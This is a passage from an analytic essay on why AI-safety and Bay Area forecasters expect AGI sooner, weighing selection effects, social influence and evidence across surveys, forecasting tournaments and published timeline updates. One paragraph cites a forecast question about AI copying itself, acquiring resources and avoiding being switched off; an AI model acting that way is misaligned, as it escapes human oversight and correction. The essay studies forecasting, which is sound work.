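A question about something measurable avoids most of these problems. METR measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. LEAP's panelists forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

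In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported his estimate that the length of tasks AI can handle was doubling every four months. When the LEAP survey opened later that month, the record task length at 80% success was an hour and a half. At Kokotajlo's rate, it would reach eight hours about ten months later, in early 2027. The experts' date for the same threshold is about three years after that, and different definitions can't explain the gap.

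The three-year gap on eight-hour tasks is similar in proportion to the gap on AGI. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's rate implied eight-hour tasks by early 2027, about ten months away, while the experts expected them in 2030, about four years away, or roughly five times as long. His median for AI as good as top experts at nearly everything was 2030, about four years away, while the experts' date for AGI was 24 years away, or six times as long. A single disagreement about how fast AI is improving could therefore produce both gaps. Kokotajlo is only one forecaster, and his dates are earlier than most of the summit's, but his case suggests that better definitions would not remove all of the disagreement.

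Some of the panel's answers also became outdated almost immediately. Panelists expected the record at the end of 2026 to be between three and four hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Panelists who answered in April could not have seen this result, but it was available to those who answered on the last day.

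### The argument over the summit survey

When the organisers published the summit's results online, a commenter objected that they were partly the product of an echo chamber. The commenter said the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a certain cluster of ideas, given them memos by some of the cluster's most central figures, and then polled them, after which the organisers could report that leaders in the field agreed. The commenter thought the poll was useful in some ways, but guessed that the people invited represented only about 30% of thinking about AI safety and threats to human survival.

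One of the survey's organisers accepted that the guests were selected for their views, which seemed fair for an event about threats to humanity's survival, but doubted that the memos had much influence. The organisers recommended some memos at first but soon began ordering them by attendees' votes, and some of the original recommendations were not popular. Many attendees had probably thought about the questions before, and many had probably answered before reading any memos. The organiser admitted to lacking full data on this. Records of when people answered and when they opened the memos would settle it, if they exist.

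The complaint about memos was mainly about money. Several widely read memos argued for more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents then said this deserved more resources. Nobody in the discussion claimed that the memos argued that AGI would come early. The memos therefore explain the summit's spending priorities better than they explain its median AGI forecast of 2033.

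The complaint about invitations does apply to the 2033 figure. Another reader pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to see AI safety as urgent, so fewer of them become leaders in the field. People who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

The commenter described something close to the Paleo dieter's mistake of counting agreement among people chosen for agreeing. It is not an echo chamber in Nguyen's terms, because the commenter did not accuse the organisers of teaching guests to distrust outsiders. A researcher who joined the discussion named five camps in AI safety that the commenter's cluster leaves out or doesn't fully represent, including academics in machine learning and campaigners who want to pause AI. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.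 The researcher suggested that a better standard for such events was whether the organisers had invited each camp's strongest critics of the prevailing view.

The summit's respondents also agreed closely with one another, with the middle half of their dates spanning only five years. One reader estimated from a graph that the middle half of researchers' dates in 2023 ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Another participant replied that the summit's question was clearer, which would bring answers closer together, but the first reader thought the difference in who was asked mattered more.

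Forecasters whose medians agree can still be very uncertain. A person can have a median of 2033 and still think that AGI might take until 2080, as Kokotajlo's very wide forecast shows. If 59 people with that much doubt had worked from separate evidence, their medians would probably have been more scattered. They may have relied on the same evidence, borrowed dates from the same few forecasters, or been invited because their dates were early. In any of these cases, the summit provides far fewer than 59 independent opinions.

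### How joining can create a gap

A selection effect is a difference between groups caused by who joins them rather than by how membership changes people. In an invented example, a thousand AI researchers each expect AGI at one of three dates, and the earlier the date a researcher expects, the more likely they are to take a job in AI safety.

| Date the researcher expects | Researchers | Share who join AI safety | Number who join |
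|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| 2045 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| 2065 | 300 | 1% | 3 |

The median forecast for AGI is 2045 among all thousand people and 2032 among the 83 who join. This 13-year gap arises without anyone changing their mind, trusting the wrong people or learning anything. A critic who visited the 83 at work would find that nearly three-quarters of them expected AGI in 2032, and might reasonably suspect social pressure.

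Selection can also bias surveys of outsiders. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part, and those in industry were underrepresented. But the team offered $50 for a response, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and found no sign that the people who declined would have changed the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about when AI would match people at everything, a share that must have been far higher at the summit.

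Thinking more about AGI may have improved the summit attendees' forecasts. But people who expect AGI soon also tend to think about it more, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

### Whether place matters

No published survey seems to compare when Bay Area residents expect AGI with when otherwise similar people elsewhere expect it. The available evidence concerns continents, professions and the general public.

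The clearest regional difference is between continents, and it does not support the idea that Californians expect AGI earliest. In 2023, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected AI to be able to do every task about 11 years sooner than everyone else did. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, such researchers also gave significantly earlier dates than those who had studied in North America. However, where people first went to university is a poor guide to where they live now. Grace and colleagues' comparison would count someone who studied in Beijing as Asian even if they had spent the past decade in Berkeley. Respondents' citation counts and years in the field made no significant difference to their dates.

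In LEAP's first three waves, the panel's organisers compared forecasts of AI progress from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The organisers concluded that the groups largely predict similar futures. If economists were sceptical about AI progress and industry staff were not, their forecasts should have differed more. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the industry average could easily obscure a few people with very early dates.

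Those early waves also show that such results are easy to misread. The organisers first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030. A critic noticed that panelists had actually estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. A panelist could have answered "23%" whether they were almost certain of that share or merely thought it the most likely one. The organisers corrected the wording. In Wave 8, panelists did give a probability, but it was still the probability that their colleagues would agree AGI exists.

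The general public in the Bay Area thinks differently about AI from people elsewhere in California. *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (Klaus and Baldassare, 2025) reports on a survey of Californians from the summer of 2025. Workers in the Bay Area were more likely than those in Los Angeles to use AI every day. More than half of Bay Area workers said AI had already affected their career plans or was making them think about their job prospects, while most workers elsewhere in the state reported no such effect.

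But Bay Area residents were less likely than other Californians to think that AI would reduce the number of jobs. The opposite result would be more likely if the whole region expected AI to do nearly all human work within a few years. Bay Area residents were also more worried about AI inventing facts and lowering the quality of work, which are complaints that regular users tend to have. The survey had no question about AGI dates, but it gives no support to the idea that people come to expect AGI soon just by living in the region. Many residents may have no social ties to the AI researchers who live near them.

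### Early dates in London, late dates in San Francisco

Two of the best-known forecasters with short timelines, DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, are based in London. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November, Digg reported that Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

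Hassabis's forecast used to be further from those of his Californian rivals. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's second term. That August, Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, possibly at the lower end. This difference of a few years could reflect where the three chief executives live, but it could just as easily reflect their companies' products, their definitions or their temperaments.

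Some people in San Francisco expect AGI to take decades. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu left the research group Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a start-up in the city that works on automating jobs. In a podcast interview, they argued that a shortage of computing power would slow progress towards AGI, and that the need for physical skills and real experiments would then slow its effects. One listener thought many of these points were excellent but did not think they added up to a timeline of more than 25 years. The listener suspected that long timelines suited the pair because they could build systems to replace workers without expecting an economic disaster. Sceptics usually accuse people with short timelines of having such motives.

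The survey that sceptics most often cite as evidence for long AI timelines is also connected to Berkeley. Katja Grace and several of her colleagues on the survey work at AI Impacts, which is based there, and Open Philanthropy helped fund the research.

These cases rule out the simplest version of the charge, that everyone in San Francisco believes AGI is near and nobody elsewhere does. But people there could still expect AGI sooner, on average, than people elsewhere.

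A person's network may matter more than where they live. Hassabis and Legg work 5,000 miles from San Francisco, but they build the same kind of AI, compete for the same staff and read the same research as people at OpenAI. The critic of the summit described its guests' shared outlook by naming two buildings, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. If networks matter more than location, comparing San Francisco with London would show little difference even if social influence were very strong, because people in the two cities would be influencing one another.

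### Following people who move

The best way to separate selection from influence would be to ask people for their dates before they move to the Bay Area and again a few years later, and to do the same with similar people who never move. Suppose that a researcher did this and found the following:

| | Median date before the move | Median date afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who move | 2040 | 2034 | 6 years earlier |
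| People who stay | 2042 | 2038 | 4 years earlier |
| Gap | 2 years | 4 years | 2 years wider |

At the end, the movers' dates were four years earlier than the stayers'. A two-year gap existed before anyone moved, because people with earlier dates were more likely to go to the Bay Area, and the other two years of the gap arose after the move. The stayers' dates also came forward by about four years, which suggests that news about AI would have brought the movers' dates forward by about as much even if they had stayed at home. A researcher who compared the groups only at the end might attribute the whole four-year gap to the Bay Area, and one who followed only the movers might attribute all six years of their change to it.

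This reasoning assumes that the movers would have changed their forecasts as much as the stayers did if they had not moved, which may be false. People often move *because* they are changing their minds. If someone's forecast has already dropped from 2050 to 2040 over the past year, it may keep dropping wherever they live. The researcher can check for this by asking for forecasts several times before the move and seeing whether the two groups were already diverging.

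The United States has long allocated many of its skilled-worker visas by lottery, which could also help separate the effect of living in the Bay Area from selection. Among foreign engineers with job offers from Bay Area companies, winners and losers would have had similar ambitions and AI timelines before the lottery. If their timelines later differed, the difference would be hard to attribute to selection.

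The study would need about 140 movers and 140 stayers to have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-year effect, if changes in individuals' forecast dates have a standard deviation of six years. That is many more people than the summit's 59 respondents.

LEAP already does the most difficult part of the design, which is asking the same people repeatedly. In Wave 8, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, as they had about nine months earlier. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved. A single survey in 2026 would have shown that they nearly agreed, but not that the gap had recently been wider. If the Forecasting Research Institute also recorded where panelists live,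 it could begin to measure what happens when one moves, though few will.

### What the second half of the gap could be

People who move to the Bay Area may have good reasons to change their forecasts. Those who join an AI company gain access to its unreleased models, and others may meet engineers who explain an argument better than any blog post did. So even the two years of the gap that arose after the move would not prove that social pressure distorts timelines there.

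Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had expected only slightly faster progress. A newcomer who moved towards the leaders' near-term forecasts during that time would usually have become more accurate, whatever their reasons.

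If early access explains those two years, the gap should be temporary, like any gap based on private results. In the example, the stayers' median would fall to 2034 a year or so after the movers' did.

Another test would be to follow people who leave the Bay Area. An engineer who moves from San Francisco to Boston keeps what she has learned, although some of it will go out of date, but she no longer has to defend her timeline to the people she socialized with there. If people who leave tend to move back towards later dates without any news to justify the change, their Bay Area forecasts were probably due partly to social influence.

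A researcher could also ask people who move to Berkeley when they expect AGI, once in an anonymous survey and once in a discussion with colleagues. Pressure to fit in should make the public dates earlier than the private ones, while new information should affect both equally. If someone says 2040 in the survey and 2034 to her colleagues, the six-year gap would suggest pressure to fit in rather than a change in what she believes.

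## Whether opponents and new evidence change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about the dangers of AI and given them weeks or months to persuade one another. Both times they ended up almost as far apart as they began. The main question in both projects was whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, not when AGI will arrive. In the second project, the two sides disagreed much less about whether AGI would arrive this century than about the risk of catastrophe. Even so, the projects are the best available evidence of what happens when people who worry about AI spend many hours with well-informed opponents.

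### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI and other threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants therefore had a reason to address people who disagreed with them.

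*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of AI experts or superforecasters. At the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The groups were closer on the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

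Karger and colleagues argue that this stubbornness would be puzzling in people who were carefully weighing evidence, but less so in people who look for evidence that they are right, especially when nobody can check their forecasts for decades. As evidence, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. People in an epistemic bubble would be likely to make this mistake, because they take their friends' opinions as typical. One participant later admitted that they had spent so much time on LessWrong that they "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent progress was mostly hype, and that they came to the tournament unprepared to explain why they disagreed. But sceptics made a similar mistake when they underestimated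 how worried others were. This makes the overestimate weaker evidence of a bubble, since many people assume that others think as they do.

### Eight weeks with the other side

Some readers thought the tournament was not a fair test. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, which also covered a dozen other questions, was too little to absorb them. Others complained that engagement had faded over the summer, or that few of the experts knew much about machine learning.

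The institute designed its second project partly to answer these complaints. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran through April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and they tried to summarize each other's views. Participants also argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in when the discussion became combative.

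The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project over the eight weeks, compared with 31 for the concerned group. They also had more material, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI might make this the most important century, and three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The project was therefore a more thorough test of whether the case for concern would persuade the sceptics than of whether the case against it would persuade the concerned group.

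The way the organisers recruited participants limits what we can infer from the results about the Bay Area. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended people for the concerned group, and the organisers then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. They wanted people who could explain their views clearly and collaborate, and such people are among the most likely to know the other side's views already. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. All 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, so one long discussion had already failed to persuade them.

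### How far the estimates moved

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The medians moved slightly towards each other. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The odds that the concerned group gave to catastrophe were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end. If each group had treated the other as equally good judges and they had met halfway in log odds, both would have finished at around 1.8%.

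Some of this small movement had nothing to do with opponents. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than expected. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only weeks before the project began, and regulators were starting to respond. Only one gave a reason that sounds like learning from an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

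These results count slightly against group polarization. If discussion had pushed each side further in the direction it already leaned, the concerned group should have become more worried, and nobody in it did. The sceptics' results are less clear, because their median rose while their mean fell. But each side spent much of its time talking to the other, and earlier experiments had found that mixed groups behave differently from like-minded ones. Eleven worried researchers who talked only to each other might have become more worried.

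### Whether each side knew the other's case

When the project ended, participants wrote down the three arguments they thought were strongest on each side. The two groups' lists matched well. Concerned participants knew that sceptics doubted long chains of theoretical reasoning and thought it would be very hard to kill every human. Sceptics knew that concerned participants thought AI was improving faster than expected and that nobody yet knew how to control a system much smarter than people. The two groups' forecasts still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

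This is good evidence that these 22 people were not in a bubble, at least by the end. People in a bubble should change their minds when they hear the arguments they have been missing, but these people heard them and mostly kept their views. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence "moderate" in one part of their report and "strong" in another. Moderate seems right, because the researchers judged for themselves whether the lists matched. They did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them, and some participants said without being asked that it had not.

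The sceptics' own arguments included the claim that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, but the researchers' digest of the concerned group's summaries has no heading for it. Some concerned participants did mention delays elsewhere in their answers, and one thought the sceptics' most helpful point was how long it might take to integrate AI into the economy. The concerned participants had only three arguments to list, so they may have left timing out because they did not think it was central to the sceptics' case, rather than because they had never heard the argument.

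### Distrust or different starting assumptions

A group could understand its opponents perfectly and still not change its mind because it is an echo chamber, or because both sides are reasonable but began with different assumptions and learned nothing new about AI from two months of conversation.

The groups started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to treat survival as the default and multiply the probabilities of everything that would have to go wrong. Five steps, each with a 40% chance, give a 1% chance of catastrophe. Several concerned participants instead asked how many things would have to go right. If survival depends on five things, each with a 90% chance, there is a 41% chance that at least one fails. A person could study the other group's calculation, find no error, and still disagree with its starting assumption.

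The groups also used different historical comparisons. Sceptics thought about how slowly the world usually changes, while concerned participants thought about what happened to large mammals when humans reached new continents. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed over whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

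Participants did not expect events in the next few years to settle their dispute, which suggests that it was not mostly about those years. The question that seemed most likely to bring them together was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between them. Most of that would come from the concerned person becoming slightly less worried if no group reported such a finding.

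There were also signs of distrust. One sceptic complained that the concerned group spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity", which is close to the charge against San Francisco. But seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, and only four of the 22 said they were dissatisfied. Members of a strict echo chamber would be unlikely to rate outsiders so well.

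### Whose change of mind would matter

The clearest evidence of selective trust came from questions about other people's future opinions. For each possible event before 2030, the researchers calculated how much a participant expected to learn from it about the risk of catastrophe. They expressed this as a percentage of what the participant would learn by finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

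| What might happen by 2030 | Value to the median sceptic | Value to the median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0% | 2.43% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities described above | 0.90% | 1.35% |

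For each group, the most informative event before 2030 was a change of mind among people it already trusted. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. One sceptic said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so there was little reason to follow them if they changed their minds.

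Here the sceptics gave less weight to the other side's authorities than the worried side did, although critics usually accuse the worried side of ignoring outsiders. The comparison is not quite a test of open-mindedness, because in both cases the opponents would be moving towards the participant's view, and people may not learn much when an opponent comes to agree with them. A better question would have been how sceptics would react if alignment researchers studied the matter for seven more years and doubled their estimates.

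People may rely on trusted peers for reasons other than conformity. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly reasoned that if people they respect change their minds by 2030, something important must have happened. This is sensible for one person, but if everyone in a group waits for respected colleagues to change their minds first, the group may respond late to new evidence and then shift all at once.

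Each group could justify trusting its own side only if that side had a better record, and in 2023 neither side had a record on questions about 2100. On the 38 near-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, the two sides of the earlier tournament did about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

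People were also poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three lowered their estimates during the project because of how policymakers and the public were responding. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant said that two deadly AI incidents of increasing size would raise their estimate to 37%. When the organisers asked a similar question and allowed an hour, the answer was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. Insiders' claims about what evidence would lengthen their timelines are therefore worth checking against how they respond when that evidence arrives.

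### How far the groups disagreed about dates

The two groups nearly agreed on whether something like AGI would arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

People can agree about 2100 and still have very different timelines. Someone with a median date of 2035 and someone with a median date of 2080 could both give a 90% probability by the end of the century. The study did not collect median dates for this kind of AI, but it did collect forecasts of when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The medians were 2045 and 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said never.

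Sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay after AI masters most mental work. The last few percent of tasks might be very hard to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars. AI would need robots to control much of the physical world. Even very capable AI might go largely unused because it cost too much or people decided against it. The median sceptic thought this had a 20% chance of happening by 2100.

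Differences over timing also explain part of the disagreement about catastrophe. The researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including AI halving the human population or making most people's lives miserable.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
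| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were fairly close, but the concerned group expected most of the danger within a lifetime. A sceptic who came to expect rapid change soon after AGI might therefore become much more worried about this century without changing their mind about whether AI is dangerous.

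### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

People who barely respond to opponents may still respond to events. The AI Futures Project is a useful case because its members publish their forecasts and explain each change. When they began writing *AI 2027*, the dates in the scenario were close to Kokotajlo's median at the time, as Lifland explained on AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode. Lifland's own median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was later, and it moved like this:

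| When Lifland gave the forecast | Median date | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 | The team's models of progress in AI coding gave early dates, but Lifland allowed for the models being wrong |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the models, and evidence that AI was slowing some programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | AI coding had improved faster than expected |

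Some journalists covered the later dates as a retreat. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead responded with a post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, showing that the team's medians had shifted gradually.

Between January and April 2026, the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August both moved slightly earlier again, and the team estimated that real progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The August forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so they are not perfectly comparable with the earlier ones.

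This record is hard to reconcile with a group that simply talks itself into ever earlier dates. For most of 2025, people who think and talk about AGI arriving soon for a living were moving their forecasts later. Kokotajlo and Lifland also didn't settle on the same date, despite working closely together. Their forecasts for the arrival of the automated coder were a little over two years apart in January 2026 and about two years apart in April.

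Social influence still had some effect. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a little weight to the fact that researchers they respect at AI companies kept predicting, publicly and privately, that AI would soon automate AI research. They reasoned that if nobody at those companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. Other forecasters describe their own views by reference to the team's. In the comments on the April update, one forecaster first placed their own dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at the numbers again and decided their dates were close to Lifland's, adding that their views weren't very stable.

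Deference to two other researchers made one of Kokotajlo's forecasts later by an estimated six months at most. His simple model in August assumed that AI already made programmers twice as fast, and that the automated coder would arrive when AI made them 20 times as fast. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times the original speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings. He used five months per doubling, partly out of deference, which gives a total of 21 months. The three and a half months per doubling that Anthropic's staff surveys suggested would give 15.

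The August update also shows how agreement between methods can mislead even a careful forecaster. Kokotajlo predicted when the automated coder would arrive in three ways, based on the length of tasks AI can do, how much it speeds up coding, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But he had supplied guesses for all of them, so the forecasts were not independent. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the team may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views, though its members mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers.

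### When everyone's dates move together

Timelines have also shortened among people who expect AGI later. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, observed in 2025 that even "long" timelines had become short. People now considered sceptics often expect human-level AI within a couple of decades, which would once have been a bold prediction. The 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers show the same shift. The experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel have also come to expect larger effects from AI.

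The passage of time explains part of Toner's observation. Someone who predicted in 2015 that AGI would arrive by 2045 had a 30-year timeline, and if they haven't changed their mind, they now have a 19-year one. But this doesn't explain forecasts whose dates have moved earlier.

Group polarization on its own predicts that early and late forecasters will move in opposite directions, so common evidence better explains a shift in the same direction. Common evidence can also narrow the gap between them without either side persuading the other. If one forecaster expects AGI in six years and another in 24, and both learn that AI is improving 25% faster than they had thought, each remaining wait shrinks by a fifth. The first forecaster's date moves about one year earlier and the second's almost five, so the second forecaster seems to be conceding to the first, although both have made the same correction.

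Polarization could still be occurring when two groups both move their forecasts earlier. If one forecaster's expected wait for advanced AI fell from six years to three while another's fell from 24 to 19, the first would have cut theirs by half and the second by only about a fifth. Researchers should therefore compare the proportion by which each group's remaining time changes, as well as the direction. A larger proportional change among forecasters who expect AI sooner could mean that they had exaggerated the news in discussion, or that they had seen better evidence, such as unreleased models.

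Shared social influence could produce the same pattern as shared evidence. Sceptics and insiders read many of the same interviews with the heads of AI companies. If those executives start naming earlier dates, both groups may move their forecasts earlier even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

Timing could help show whether forecasters are responding to new evidence or to other people's opinions. A widely read essay may appear in a month with no important new models, and an important test result may attract little attention outside a small group of specialists. Forecasts that jump after the essay but not after the test result are probably following opinion. Forecasting sites that record predictions daily could supply the data. Researchers would have to classify events as evidence or opinion beforehand, because afterwards they could easily sort them to suit the answer they wanted.

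When forecasters publish their calculations, outsiders can also check how much of a change in a forecast came from measurements. In early 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a person about an hour and a half. Kokotajlo had assumed that the length of these tasks doubled every five and a half months, and that an automated coder would need to handle tasks lasting three working years, or about 6,000 hours. Reaching that length would take 12 more doublings, or 66 months. In April he changed the doubling time to four months, which cuts the wait to 48 months. He also reduced the required task length to one working year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him, which cuts the wait further to 42 months.

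The team's full model is more complicated and gives earlier dates. In this simple version, 18 of the 24 months come from a faster trend, which a sceptic can check against METR's published results. The other six come from one person's impression of a new model, so a critic looking for the influence of friends and colleagues should start there.

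## Whether accurate forecasts clear a community of the charge

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2033, but many shorter-range forecasts about AI have already resolved. People in the timeline community did fairly well on those for 2025 and 2026, while superforecasters tended to expect too little progress. This record is weaker evidence against the charge than it seems, because people can be right after copying one another or wrong after reasoning carefully.

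### Four AI questions from 2022

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 answered 172 questions, and 38 of these had known answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI, but superforecasters did so by more:

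| What AI achieved | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
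| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On climate technology, by contrast, experts overestimated progress more than superforecasters did. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also made the larger overestimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have done better because they understood AI. But people who work on a technology may tend to be optimistic about it, and AI happened to be the one that advanced quickly.

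### The Millennium Prize problems

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. That August and September, members of the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by 2030. The median estimate was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

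AI solved a Millennium Prize problem within a year. In September 2026, OpenAI used AI to show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but not without controversy. *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reported that OpenAI had put thousands of AI agents on the question.

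A second followed on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed every step.

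These results do not show that the panel's 20% was foolish, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The panel's question is also still officially open, since a solution counts only once the Clay Institute recognises it. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so a solution must be published by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030. The institute took seven years to recognise the solution to the one problem solved earlier.

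Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave a 40% chance for 2030, twice the panel's figure. He had read the Clay Institute's rules and used them to put the chance for 2027 at only 2%. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize problem. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating. Hassabis turned out to be nearly right about the date, though he was wrong about the company.

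Mayland was surprised that other panelists had not given the remark more weight, and suggested that some of them might never have seen it. If so, they were in a small epistemic bubble of their own, missing an insider's opinion.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 18 people had made a similar forecast in answer to *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve… a Millennium Prize Problem* (2024). They put the chance at about 27% before 2030, with a median date of August 2035. But the question required the AI to work without human help and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof would fail the first condition, since Alpöge and Claude worked on it together.

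### How insiders did

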